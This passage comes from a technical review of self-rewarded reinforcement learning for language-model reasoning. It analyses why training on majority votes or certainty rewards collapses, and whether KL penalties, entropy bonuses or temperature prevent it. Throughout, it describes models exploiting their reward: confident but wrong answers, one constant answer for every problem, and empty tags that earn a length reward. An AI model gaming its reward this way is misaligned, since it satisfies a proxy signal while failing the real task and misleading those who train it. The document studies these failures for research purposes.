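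A light penalty hardly discourages this. Even if the reference model would write 0 at that point only once in a million tries, the penalty for switching is only about 0.07 at β = 0.005, while the reward for agreement can reach 1. The outcome is consistent with exploitation under a weak penalty, but there was no run without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty helped preserve the reasoning.

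The two new methods also show how little the penalty mattered. With the paraphrases and β = 0.005, training was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. With the teacher and β = 0.001, it was stable on both. The more reliable method had the lighter penalty, and its reference policy was the teacher, which moved with the model. Under the published schedule, only about a fifth of the starting model's weight remains in the teacher after 300 steps. A penalty this light, measured from a moving reference, can't plausibly explain the stability, and the new source of votes is a much better explanation.

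### What happens with a range of coefficients?

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which proposed training on self-certainty, varied the strength of the KL penalty. It found a trade-off between stability and performance, with the highest accuracy at moderate values.

This is more informative than another failure at 0.005 because it shows that the strength of the penalty matters for at least one self-reward. It doesn't identify the cause, though, since reward exploitation and unstable training would both make accuracy highest at a moderate penalty. If the model exploits its reward, a moderate penalty can keep it from going too far while leaving it room to improve. If training is unstable, a moderate penalty can steady it, but a heavier one can stop the model from learning.

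To separate the effects of self-reward from those of the optimizer or general training setup, a sweep would need a label control at every KL coefficient. If the control also does best with a moderate penalty, part of the problem is probably in the optimizer or setup. If the control does best with no penalty but the self-rewarded run needs one, the self-reward is the likelier cause.

### The results together

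| Runs | Self-reward | β | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Majority vote | 0 and 0.005 | About 270 | Collapse about 40 steps later, more variance |
| He and colleagues | Token entropy, log-probability, probability | 0 and 0.005 | About 270 | Collapse with and without the penalty |
| He and colleagues | Self-certainty | 0 and 0.005 | About 270 | No collapse with the penalty, and probably none without it |
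| *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, 1.5B model | Four certainty rewards | 0 and 0.005 | 80 to 200 | Decline in all runs, solution lengths differed |
| *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, 7B model | Four certainty rewards | 0 and 0.005 | About 105 | Slower collapse, little change in final accuracy |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote | 0.001 only, faulty estimator | 1,200 | Collapse |
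| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary self-rewards | Self-certainty, entropy, majority vote | Probably 0.001 or 0.005 | 170 to 330 | Collapse in most settings |
| Zhang and colleagues, paraphrase method | Majority vote on a paraphrase | 0.005 only | 170 to 330 | Stable on MATH, collapse on DAPO |
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | Self-certainty | Several values | – | Best accuracy with a moderate penalty |

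None of the comparisons between KL coefficients of 0 and 0.005 clearly shows the penalty preventing collapse, which would require the run without a penalty to collapse and the penalized run to keep improving well past that point. The sweep in the last row is most likely to contain such a case, since its more heavily penalized runs were more stable.

### How long does a run need to be?

A run that ends before it collapses can't distinguish prevention from delay. The earlier equation for sharpening under a fixed majority label, in which $L$ is the log-odds of the majority answer, shows how long a run may need to be. Starting from the reference policy, the model has moved by

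$$L - L_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1 - e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}$$

after time $t$. Suppose that it counts as collapsed once it has moved by 5, which takes the majority share from 40% to 99%. Without a penalty, this happens at $t = 5$. With one, it happens at

$$t = -\frac{\ln(1 - 5\beta)}{\beta}$$

if β is below 0.2, and never if β is 0.2 or more.

| β | Time to collapse, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
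| 0.005 | 1.01 times as long |
| 0.1 | 1.4 times |
| 0.15 | 1.8 times |
| 0.19 | 3.2 times |
| 0.2 or more | Never |

Setting β = 0.15 only delays collapse, while β = 0.25 prevents it. When the unpenalized run collapses, the majority shares in these two runs are 96% and 92%. Neither has collapsed and both are still sharpening, so an experimenter who stopped then would report that both values prevent collapse.

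In this model, training for three times as long as the unpenalized run takes to collapse would be enough to show the delayed collapse for every β up to about 0.188. Only values between 0.188 and 0.2 would remain ambiguous. Real training is noisier and involves many problems at once, so three times is only a rough guide, but it is much longer than most of these experiments lasted.

This doubt applies to several of the apparently stable runs above. Zhang and colleagues' paraphrase method was stable on MATH, where training lasted 170 to 220 steps, and collapsed on DAPO, where it lasted 300 to 330. They suggest that the MATH problems led to more varied paraphrases, but the shorter runs could also be part of the reason. Shafayat and colleagues saw a clear collapse on a 12,000-problem version of MATH only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. If they had tried a heavier penalty on those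 problems and stopped after one pass, the penalty would have seemed to work.

A run without a KL penalty can look as successful as a run with one. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Qwen3-4B trained on self-certainty for 105 steps with no KL penalty and scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 34.6% for its label control. If that run had included a penalty, readers might easily have credited the penalty for the result.

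Majority-vote training on a small set of problems can stop changing by itself, as in Shafayat and colleagues' run on 30 AIME problems. *TTRL* (2025) trains separately on each benchmark's problems, so even a long stable run would be weak evidence that its light penalty prevents collapse.

The shape of the curves can help when a longer run is too expensive. If the penalty has stopped the sharpening, the log-odds of the majority answer should level off while groups still disagree on some answers. If the log-odds are still rising at the end, the penalty has only slowed the sharpening so far. Log-odds are better for this than the majority share, which flattens near 100% even when nothing limits the sharpening.

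## What did the entropy ablations find, and which entropy did they protect?

An entropy term can stop majority-vote training from making a model give the same answer every time it attempts a problem. The clearest experiment shows this for a bonus on rare final answers, not for the usual bonus on token entropy. The rare-answer bonus worked only when it was strong enough to outweigh the majority vote, and the model's accuracy then stayed close to its starting level. Interpreting such results requires knowing which entropy a collapse lowers and which the added term raises, because the two often differ.

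### Which entropy does each collapse lower?

In the `\boxed{1}` run by Shafayat and colleagues, token entropy rose as the text became random. When they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, accuracy held up and entropy did not rise sharply. The warning sign in these runs was therefore rising token entropy, whereas an entropy bonus is meant to prevent a fall. An entropy floor would have had no effect in the collapsed state, because entropy was far above any sensible floor.

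Token entropy fell in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs and fell sharply under the certainty rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*. Under those rewards, the average negative log-probability per token dropped from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 within 100 steps, compared with 0.92 in the label control.

The table shows which entropies each main form of collapse affects. The last column is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

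| Form of collapse | Token entropy | Variety of final answers | Likely effect of a token-entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text, then the same answer to every problem | Very high | None | Rewards the random text |
| Sound reasoning, then the same answer to every problem | Probably near normal | None | Hardly affects the answer |
| Each problem's own majority answer | Lower than in the label control | One answer per problem | Opposes the fall in entropy |
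| Repetitive or very short text under certainty rewards | Very low | Not reported | Opposes the self-reward |

Token entropy and answer entropy are related, but loosely. The total entropy of a solution is the expected sum of its token entropies, and it splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{solution}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{answer}).$$

A token-entropy bonus raises the total entropy of a solution, and in a long solution almost all of the possible increase is in the wording rather than the final answer. Eight equally likely answers contribute 2.08 nats. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the wording of a 1,000-token solution could contribute up to about 11,900 nats, although text with that much entropy would be random tokens.

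This makes it hard to protect the variety of answers with a token bonus. In Hwang and Hwang's ten-answer example, an entropy bonus on the answers needs the same coefficient as their penalty, at least 0.363 for a majority vote in groups of 16. Shen's fixed token bonus of 0.002, which made entropy fluctuate wildly even with correct answers, is about 180 times smaller. The comparison is rough because training programs average over tokens in different ways. Still, a token bonus would probably turn the reasoning into noise before it was strong enough to keep the answers varied.

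The hyperparameter comparisons by He and colleagues did not include an entropy bonus. They varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL coefficient and number of samples per problem, and their default runs had neither a KL nor an entropy term. Their finding that nearly every setting eventually degrades therefore doesn't cover entropy bonuses.

### What if the reward is itself an entropy?

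When the self-reward is negative token entropy, $-H$, adding an entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$ gives a net reward of $(\alpha - 1)H$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the incentive to lower entropy is half as strong as it was without the bonus. At $\alpha = 1$ there is no incentive either way, and at $\alpha = 2$ the incentive to raise entropy is as strong as the original incentive to lower it.

If a run collapses without the bonus but stays intact at $\alpha = 1$, reward exploitation and an optimization pathology would explain the result equally well. The bonus cancels the reward that the model was exploiting. That also makes every advantage zero, so the parameters stop changing and noisy or oversized updates can't do any damage.

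GRPO's rescaling can make the ablation even more misleading. Take two solutions with token entropies of 0.2 and 0.6 nats. GRPO turns their rewards of −0.2 and −0.6 into advantages of +1 and −1. Adding a bonus with $\alpha = 0.9$ before the rescaling shrinks the rewards to −0.02 and −0.06, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. At $\alpha = 1.1$ the advantages switch to −1 and +1. An experimenter who tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would conclude that the bonus has no effect, while one who tried 1.1 would see the model become more random.

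The bonus is more often added to the loss, where it only partly cancels the reward. The reward then makes the model write more of the texts in which its predictions are confident, while the bonus flattens its next-token distribution in whatever texts it writes. These effects still oppose each other, so it remains ambiguous what it means if the bonus prevents collapse, but they no longer balance at exactly $\alpha = 1$.

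Self-certainty is harder to cancel with an entropy bonus because it has no upper limit, while token entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.9 nats for 150,000 tokens. For any fixed bonus strength, a sufficiently extreme distribution therefore increases the self-certainty reward, before any rescaling, by more than it reduces the bonus.

### Three regimes for a majority vote

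A majority-vote reward doesn't contain an entropy that a bonus could cancel term by term, but the vote and the bonus still have opposing effects. Hwang and Hwang worked out when each effect is stronger. They model training on a single problem with $n$ possible answers and track the average change in the answer probabilities.

They use "collapse" to mean a model settling on one answer to a problem, which is sharpening. Accuracy can rise when this happens, so their collapse differs from the fall in accuracy that ended the runs above.

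Their simplest case combines the agreement reward from earlier with a pull towards giving every answer equally often, which they call smoothing and weight by a coefficient $c$. Suppose the leading answer has probability $M$ and the other $n-1$ answers share the rest equally. The expected advantage of the leading answer is

$$\frac{(1-M)(nM-1)}{n-1},$$

which is positive whenever the answer leads. The reward pushes $M$ up in proportion to $M$ times this advantage, and smoothing pulls it down in proportion to $c(M - 1/n)$. Setting the two equal gives

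$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M).$$

The right side starts at $1/n$ when all the answers are equally likely, peaks at $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ when $M = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and falls to zero as $M$ approaches 1. This produces three regimes:

- If $c$ is below $1/n$, only sharpened policies are stable. The model commits to one answer from almost any start.
- If $c$ is between $1/n$ and $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$, sharpened and spread-out policies are both stable, and the starting point decides which one the model reaches.
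- If $c$ is above $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$, only spread-out policies are stable.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278. Between them, the smoothing needed to prevent sharpening depends on how far ahead the leading answer already is:

| Starting share of the leading answer | Smoothing needed |
|---|---|
| Barely above 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.28 |

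A coefficient of 0.2 therefore prevents sharpening if the leading answer starts with a 20% share, but not if it starts with 30%. Two teams could run the same ablation on starting models of different confidence, or add the term at different points in training, and get opposite results even though the cause is the same.

A model can also commit to an answer without being certain of it. At $c = 0.1$, the sharpened model gives its leading answer 90% of the time, and at $c = 0.2$ about 76% of the time.

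Both boundaries are higher under the majority vote than under the agreement reward. With ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.363 and 0.766 for the majority vote, compared with 0.0875 and 0.243 for the agreement reward. Smoothing of 0.3 would therefore spread the answers out from any start under the agreement reward but leave the model committed to one answer under the majority vote. With an entropy bonus instead of smoothing, the majority vote's lower boundary is still 0.363, but its upper boundary is 0.546.

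These majority-vote figures come from exact sums over every possible group of samples, but only for a model with one leading answer and all the others equally likely. Hwang and Hwang haven't proved that models with less regular distributions behave the same way.

### Do the boundaries depend on the optimizer?

In the theory, the coefficient needed to prevent sharpening doesn't depend on the step size, whereas it should if oversized steps caused the sharpening. When smoothing is part of the loss, the learning rate changes how fast the model moves but not the point where the reward and the smoothing balance.

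Hwang and Hwang tested this on a small network that chose among 256 ordered actions under the agreement reward. With ordered actions, smoothing spreads probability to neighbouring actions instead of equally to all actions. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the coefficient needed to prevent sharpening varied by a factor of at most 1.09. When they applied the same smoothing as a separate step with its own fixed size, the required coefficient rose almost in proportion to the learning rate, from 0.095 at a rate of 0.1 to 0.287 at 0.3 and 0.892 at 1.

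The threshold stayed the same in one arrangement and changed in the other. A balance between the reward and the smoothing explains this difference, while an optimizer taking steps that were too large would not. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the cause than a single report of prevention or failure. The choice of optimizer mattered a little: the threshold was up to 13% higher on average with AdamW than with plain gradient descent.

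### A bonus for rare answers

For free-form mathematics, where the possible answers can't be listed in advance, Hwang and Hwang use a bonus based on the answers in each group. If $N$ of the $G$ samples give the same answer as sample $j$, then $j$ receives

$$b_j = -\ln(N/G),$$

multiplied by a coefficient $c_b$. An answer that appears once in a group of 16 has $b = \ln 16$, or 2.77, while one that appears 15 times has only 0.06. The average of $b_j$ over the group estimates the answer entropy, so the bonus raises the variety of final answers and leaves the wording of the reasoning alone.

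Its threshold follows from a group that is almost unanimous. Suppose that 15 of 16 samples agree. Each of them gets 1 from the vote and $0.06c_b$ from the bonus, while the dissenting sample gets 0 from the vote and $2.77c_b$ from the bonus. The dissenter comes out ahead if $c_b \ln 15 > 1$, which means that $c_b$ must exceed 0.37. For any group size, the threshold is

$$c_b^* = \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}.$$

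This calculation assumes that the program adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the division magnifies only the vote. In the same group, the standard deviation of the votes is 0.24, so the dissenter's advantage from the vote becomes −3.87. The bonus contributes $2.54c_b$, so $c_b$ now has to exceed 1.53 to outweigh the vote.

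A model whose answers still vary needs less than that, because its votes have a larger standard deviation. The table gives the thresholds for free-form answers.

| Group size | Bonus added before the division | Added after, answers still varied | Added after, answers nearly unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

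For a model with varied answers, adding the bonus after the division requires a coefficient 2.3 to 2.7 times larger than adding it before. The factor is about 3 with ten possible answers and 8 for a nearly unanimous model in groups of 64. A coefficient of 0.6 could therefore prevent sharpening in one program and fail in another, even if both papers described the bonus identically.

Below its threshold, a bonus added before GRPO rescales the rewards may have no effect. If the answers other than the leading one are all different, the samples in a group have only two distinct total rewards, and after rescaling the advantages don't depend on the size of the gap between them. For groups of 16, the advantages are then the same at $c_b = 0.3$ as at $c_b = 0$. A researcher who tried only small coefficients would see no trend and might wrongly conclude that diversity has nothing to do with the problem.

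How the program handles missing answers can also change the outcome. If it leaves out samples without a readable answer, the threshold for a group of eight rises from 0.51 to 0.56 when one is missing and to 0.62 when two are. At $c_b = 0.6$, the bonus would therefore be strong enough with one missing answer but too weak with two.

### A test with single-letter answers

Hwang and Hwang first tested the entropy bonus on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, using 64 ten-option questions. The model answered each with a single letter and no reasoning text, so token entropy and answer entropy were the same quantity, and the model couldn't increase the bonus by randomizing its wording.

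They trained models with group sizes from 8 to 64, using bonus coefficients about 0.8 and 1.2 times the predicted thresholds and adding the bonus either before or after the division. Every run that started with varied answers collapsed at the lower coefficient, and none did at the higher one. The results matched the predictions even though the thresholds vary severalfold across group sizes and bonus placements.

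In these experiments, the model ended up giving most questions the same letter because the questions shared its trained parameters. The sharpened runs were therefore closer to the constant answer in Shafayat and colleagues' work than the single-problem theory would suggest. This is some evidence that an entropy bonus on each question's answers can also keep the model from collapsing onto one answer for all questions, at least when the answer is a single token.

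### What happened on free-form mathematics?

The most realistic test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 128 problems from MATH-500. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them before training. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 16 problems. Training used no KL penalty and lasted 200 steps, or 25 passes through the problems.

A problem counted as collapsed if at least 95% of its answers were the same. The counts exclude problems that were already nearly unanimous at the start or had too many missing answers. Without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the remaining problems had collapsed by the end of training, across six runs with different random seeds. Adding the bonus before the division, with $c_b = 0.6$, reduced this to at most 2%. When the bonus was added after the division with the same coefficient, 62% to 77% collapsed, about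 as many as without any bonus.

In runs at other coefficients, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 (predicted 0.51) when the bonus was added before the division, and between 1.2 and 1.8 (predicted 1.38) when it was added after. Under the simple form of the test, moving one line of code would therefore change the diagnosis from an optimization pathology to exploitation.

The close match with the predictions is much more informative. The theory derives the thresholds from the majority-vote formula and GRPO's division by finding when a dissenting sample earns more than the others. Explanations based on stale samples or noisy updates give no reason to expect a threshold near 0.51, or an increase of two to three times after moving the bonus. The experiment therefore supports the view that the reward drives the sharpening, even though a regularizer prevented it.

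The effect on accuracy was mixed:

| | Untrained model | Majority vote, no bonus | Majority vote, bonus of 0.6 before the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| Pass@32 | – | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks one of 32 solutions | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

Pass@1 rose most in the run that sharpened fully. This run collapsed by Hwang and Hwang's definition, but its accuracy hadn't fallen, so the experiment doesn't show that the entropy bonus can prevent a fall in accuracy. A set of 128 problems may be too small to produce the later stage of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw on DAPO.

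The entropy bonus raised pass@32 by keeping correct answers among the samples on more problems, but it also removed nearly all of the gain in pass@1. A separate model that scored the solutions benefited somewhat from the extra variety, though it did even better with solutions from the untrained model. The regularized run thus avoided collapse partly because it learned very little from the vote.

No control run applied the same bonus while training on correct answers, so it is unclear how much the bonus would have slowed that learning. The runs also used one model family and problems chosen to be difficult, on which plain majority-vote training didn't improve the accuracy of the majority answer.

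Larger bonus coefficients lowered both the leading answer's share and pass@1, and two of the runs above their thresholds stopped giving answers in the expected format. In theory, a coefficient above $1/\ln 2$ (about 1.44) before the division makes even two agreeing samples score lower than samples with unique answers. The model would then give as many different answers as it can.

Several other label-free methods include related terms. EVOL-RL combines the majority vote with a reward for novelty, ETTRL uses an entropy mechanism, SPINE regularizes entropy within a band, and DARE adds a bonus for rare answers before GRPO's division. Hwang and Hwang did not test any of these, so their experiments don't show whether an entropy band or floor would do better than their fixed bonus.

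### Why can't diversity correct a wrong majority?

A bonus for rare answers rewards rarity, whether or not the rare answer is correct. In the earlier example about perfect squares, a bonus of 0.6 before the division changes the advantages as follows:

| Answer | Samples | Advantage without the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (wrong) | 4 | +1.00 | +0.85 |
| 8 (correct) | 3 | −1.00 | −1.28 |
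| 44 (wrong) | 1 | −1.00 | +0.42 |

The correct answer does worst because it is too common to earn a large bonus and not common enough to win the vote. This example is one group, but the limitation is general. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration terms that treat all answers alike keep the answers in their original order of probability.

The proof relies on symmetry. For 8 to overtake 9, the two would first have to be equally probable. A rule that treats all answers alike would then change both probabilities by the same amount, so they would stay equal. The equations also determine the past from the present, so the two must always have been equal, which contradicts 9's initial lead. The result covers smoothing towards equal probabilities, entropy bonuses on the answers and the bonus for rare answers, with or without GRPO's division.

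In this model, a diversity term can affect whether and how strongly the policy concentrates on one answer, but not which answer is most likely. If the majority answer is wrong at the start, it stays wrong, and the reward can still favour it even if the diversity term prevents sharpening.

An experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with this, although it used a certainty reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's single most likely solution changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training just strengthened the original preference.

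However, the theorem describes the average update on one problem in isolation. In real training, random sampling and updates from other problems can change the order, since all problems update the same parameters. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with a majority vote, its average accuracy reached 68.1%. The untrained model's majority answers, taken over 1,024 samples, were right only 50.8% of the time. If every problem had kept its original majority answer, accuracy could not have risen above about 51%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on several problems.

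A diversity bonus might give these other influences more time to work by keeping correct answers among the samples. The MATH-500 experiment showed little sign of this in pass@1. To correct wrong majorities reliably, Hwang and Hwang recommend adding a signal that doesn't treat all answers alike, such as a verifier that can reject even a popular answer.

### Does a higher temperature help?

Raising the sampling temperature $\tau$ also adds exploration. The sampler divides the model's logits, the scores behind its probabilities, by $\tau$, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Unlike an entropy bonus, this doesn't reward the model for being uncertain, which in principle makes it a cleaner test of whether lost exploration causes collapse.

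He et al. tried temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 with the majority vote. At 0.6 and 0.8, the model sharpened quickly and the accuracy of its majority answers became unstable. At 1.2, it stayed stable for longer, but its peak performance was lower. They preferred 1.0, which gave steady early gains and a later decline.

The effect of temperature depended on the certainty reward. A temperature of 1.2 considerably delayed collapse when the reward was negative token entropy, average log-probability or probability. With self-certainty, it kept token entropy high throughout and led to lower accuracy than a temperature of 1.0. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* compared temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on programming problems and also found that temperature affects how quickly models collapse. It recommends using a high temperature and stopping early when training with these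 rewards.

Hwang and Hwang's theory predicts that if the model samples and learns at the same temperature $\tau$, its sampled answer probabilities follow the same path as at $\tau = 1$, only more slowly. With plain gradient ascent, the path takes $\tau^2$ times as long, or 1.44 times at a temperature of 1.2. With the Adam optimizer, it is like dividing the learning rate by $\tau$. In 62 of 64 simulated runs with different temperatures, optimizers and rewards, the model ended up committed to the same answer.

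Measuring certainty at a different temperature from the one used in training can reverse the apparent effect of training temperature. In one set of these simulations, Hwang and Hwang trained at temperatures of 1, 1.2 and 2 but always measured the model's certainty at 1. The model reached near-certainty after 950, 300 and 100 steps, respectively. A model that still looks varied at a high training temperature can already be almost certain at a lower one, so each run in a temperature ablation needs to be measured both at its own training temperature and at one shared by all runs.

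Either cause could explain the delay, so the temperature results don't separate the two very well. The lower peak at 1.2 is slightly more informative, because if lost exploration had been limiting the majority-vote run, more exploration should have raised the peak. But 1.2 was the highest temperature that He and colleagues tried, and the extra randomness could have reduced accuracy for unrelated reasons, so this is only weak evidence against lost exploration.

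## When one form of collapse is blocked, does another take its place?

If a regularizer blocks one form of collapse and the self-reward then rises through another, that is stronger evidence of reward exploitation than a collapse the regularizer failed to stop. This holds only if the regularizer caused the new behaviour, which is doubtful for the change from long to short programs under a KL penalty.

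The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states that each extra term in a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, which is a general reason to expect one form of collapse to replace another. In the visual-spatial runs, for example, some samples earned the length reward with empty tags.

Even a clear case of substitution has another possible explanation. Training can be unstable in several directions at once, so if a regularizer blocks the fastest-growing instability, the next fastest may take over. Ding showed in October 2026 how majority-vote training could produce this pattern.

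### The race between sharpening and a shared push

Ding set out to explain why majority-vote training collapses on large sets of problems but not on small ones, as He and colleagues had found. In the model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −, and $z_i$ is the log-odds that the model answers + to problem $i$. The log-odds have two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ moves the answers to all problems in the same direction. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a particular number or answer format. The coupling $\lambda$ is how strongly the answers depend on $v$. On average, training changes the log-odds at the rate

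$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $F(z_i)$ is the average push from the majority vote on problem $i$. For groups of three samples, this is the $p(1-p)(2p-1)$ from earlier, where $p$ is the probability of answering +. The brackets in $\langle F\rangle$ mean the average over all problems.

The first term is each problem's own sharpening and the second is the shared push, so only the first shrinks as $N$ grows. The coupling is squared because it determines both how much each update changes $v$ and how much $v$ changes each answer.

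Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, 51% of the problems lean towards + and 49% towards −, and all have the same confidence, so that $F$ is either $f$ or $-f$. The average is then $0.02f$, and the shared push is $0.0002f$ (leaving out $\eta$). With 1,000 problems, each problem's own sharpening is $0.001f$, so the + problems move towards their answer at $0.0012f$ and the − problems move towards theirs at $0.0008f$. With 10,000 problems, each problem's own sharpening is $0.0001f$, which is weaker than the shared push, so even the − problems move towards +.

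With 1,000 problems, the + side's small lead can still grow. $F$ is 0 at a probability of 50%, rises to 0.096 at 79%, and falls to 0.010 at 99%. Below 79%, problems that are further ahead push harder, which increases the lead. Above 79%, they push less and the lead stops growing. The outcome depends on whether the shared push changes the − answers before the problems sharpen past 79%.

By then, a small common push has grown by a factor of

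$$\left(\frac{0.096}{F_0}\right)^{\lambda^2 N},$$

where $F_0$ is the size of $F$ at the start. If the model starts with 62% confidence in each answer, the fraction is about 1.67. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a common push then grows 1.7-fold for 100 problems and about 170-fold for 1,000. The formula given earlier for the critical number of problems, $N_c \simeq \ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda^2 G)$, follows from asking when this growth is enough to turn the initial noise $\delta$ into a push that changes answers. $G$ is the logarithm of the fraction.

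### Simulations of the race

Ding simulated the model with random sampling, majority votes and small batches of problems. The initial majority answer was correct on 80% of problems, and the initial answers were exactly balanced between + and −, so only sampling noise could push the model toward one of them. Above the critical number of problems, the self-reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50, because the model gave the same answer to every problem and that answer was correct half the time. Below the critical number, the reward also rose, but accuracy stayed near its initial level.

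The critical number depended much more on the coupling and the initial confidence than on the noise:

| Quantity varied | Range | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling $\lambda$ | 0.035 to 0.28 | 5,750 to 60 |
| Initial confidence | 54% to 75% | 189 to 8,740 |
| Batch size, with a fixed step size | 8 to 128 | 355 to 765 |

An eightfold rise in the coupling lowered the critical number about 96-fold. This is more than the 64-fold drop expected from the square of the coupling alone, because noise also depends on the coupling. A sixteenfold increase in batch size, which cuts the noise in each update fourfold, raised the critical number only about twofold.

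Models that started above 79% confidence never collapsed, and their answers didn't change on any problem, even in runs ten times as long as usual. Near the critical value, some runs collapsed while others with identical settings did not. An ablation with only one run per setting could therefore make a chance difference look like an effect of the regularizer.

### Removing the shared direction and restoring it

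In the simulations, Ding chose the value of the coupling. To test the idea in a real network, Ding trained a small Transformer to read six digits and answer + if the first three had the larger sum and − otherwise. Brief training with correct answers brought its accuracy to between 82% and 92%. Ding then trained it without labels, using majority votes, again with groups of three.

The ordinary version of the network often collapsed to one answer, and it did so more often when there were more problems. One network collapsed in none of six runs on 16 problems and in all six runs on each set of 512 or more. Ding then made a version that computes its output for the six digits, swaps the two halves and computes the output again. It subtracts the second output from the first, so any change that favours + equally on all inputs cancels out. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs.

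That result follows partly from the network's design. Swapping the halves always reverses this network's answer, so it can't give the same answer to every input. The change removes the exploit as well as the shared direction that leads to it.

Ding's next step is more informative because it keeps the exploit available and changes only how strongly the problems share it. Ding added a single output bias with an adjustable strength, measured relative to how much an update on a problem changes that problem's own answer. At a strength of 0.3, 132 of 168 runs collapsed, and at strengths of 1 and 3, 335 of 336 did. The reward was the same throughout, so the coupling between problems strongly affected whether training collapsed.

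The theory predicts collapse less accurately in the network than in the simulations. Ding used measurements on the initial network to predict whether most runs in each setting would collapse. These predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. In one setting, the theory gave a $G$ of 0.000, meaning almost no growth of a shared push, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The couplings can change during training, and networks have other shared directions that the simple model leaves out. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

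### Balanced answers can still be wrong

The bonus on marginal answer entropy rewards balanced answers across a batch and is meant to block the shared push directly. When the model is undecided, the vote makes the shared push grow at a rate proportional to $1/8$, and a bonus with coefficient $\alpha$ shrinks it at a rate proportional to $\alpha/4$, so the two cancel at $\alpha = 1/2$. More confident models need a smaller bonus, so Ding's critical weight is at most $1/2$.

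In the simulations, no run collapsed on up to 8,192 problems when the bonus was set at $\alpha = 0.5$ or above. For models that started with 62% confidence, accuracy stayed at about 0.78, the level expected from sharpening alone.

In the Transformer, the entropy bonus prevented only collapse to a constant answer. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs collapsed this way. At $\alpha = 0.25$, 2 of 8 did, and at 0.5, 1 and 2, none of 24 did. But held-out accuracy still fell from 82% to near chance. The network gave + and − about equally often and with high confidence, but it followed a rule that had little to do with the sums. No simple feature of the input matched its answers more than 58% of the time.

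Ding attributes this to other patterns in the network that affect many problems at once. For example, an update might push half the inputs towards + and the other half towards −, according to some internal feature unrelated to the task. Such a pattern also collects signal from many problems, but it leaves the pooled answers balanced, so the bonus doesn't oppose it. In the initial network, the uniform pattern had a strength of about 14,500 on Ding's scale, and the next three had strengths of about 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300. The effect of a typical problem on itself was 94. In Ding's theory, when the bonus suppresses the uniform pattern, the next strongest grows. Ding inferred this from the initial strengths and did not show that the final answers matched a particular pattern.

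These rules all score the same under the majority vote. With ten problems, five of which have the answer +, there are 252 ways to give five + answers and five − answers, and only one is correct. A model that is certain of any one of them earns the full self-reward and the full bonus.

Researchers on clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups, met the same problem decades ago. *Deep clustering* (2018) explains that rewarding only confident assignments leads to degenerate solutions, and that a bonus on marginal entropy avoids them by favouring balanced groups. But *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (Zhang and Boykov, 2023) quotes a 1991 warning that a complex model could maximize the combined objective with "any implausible classification of the input". *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022) also notes that these methods depend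 on the true groups being equal in size, which is rare outside benchmarks.

### Is the shared instability exploitation or a pathology?

Giving the same answer to every problem is consistent with exploiting the self-reward, but the reward alone doesn't explain why training reaches that state, because a model that is certain of each problem's own majority answer gets just as much reward. The parameters shared across problems help determine which of the two states training reaches.

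Shared parameters are also useful, because they let a network apply what it learns on one problem to another. Ding's theory includes a protective coupling: sharpening the model's answers to one problem makes it more confident in its existing answers to the others. In the simulations, a strong enough protective coupling prevented collapse at every size Ding tried.

Ding's equation can also show whether the same instability would occur under a correct reward. Consider a model with 62% confidence in each answer and 80% of its answers correct, with the errors spread evenly over the + and − problems. Under the majority vote, a small common push initially grows at a rate proportional to 0.096. If the reward comes from correct answers instead, $F$ becomes $p(1-p)$ on problems whose answer is + and $-p(1-p)$ on the others, and the same push shrinks at a rate proportional to 0.035. The network, step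 size and noise are the same in both cases, so in this model the self-reward makes the shared direction unstable. The collapse is therefore best described as exploitation that training reaches through an instability.

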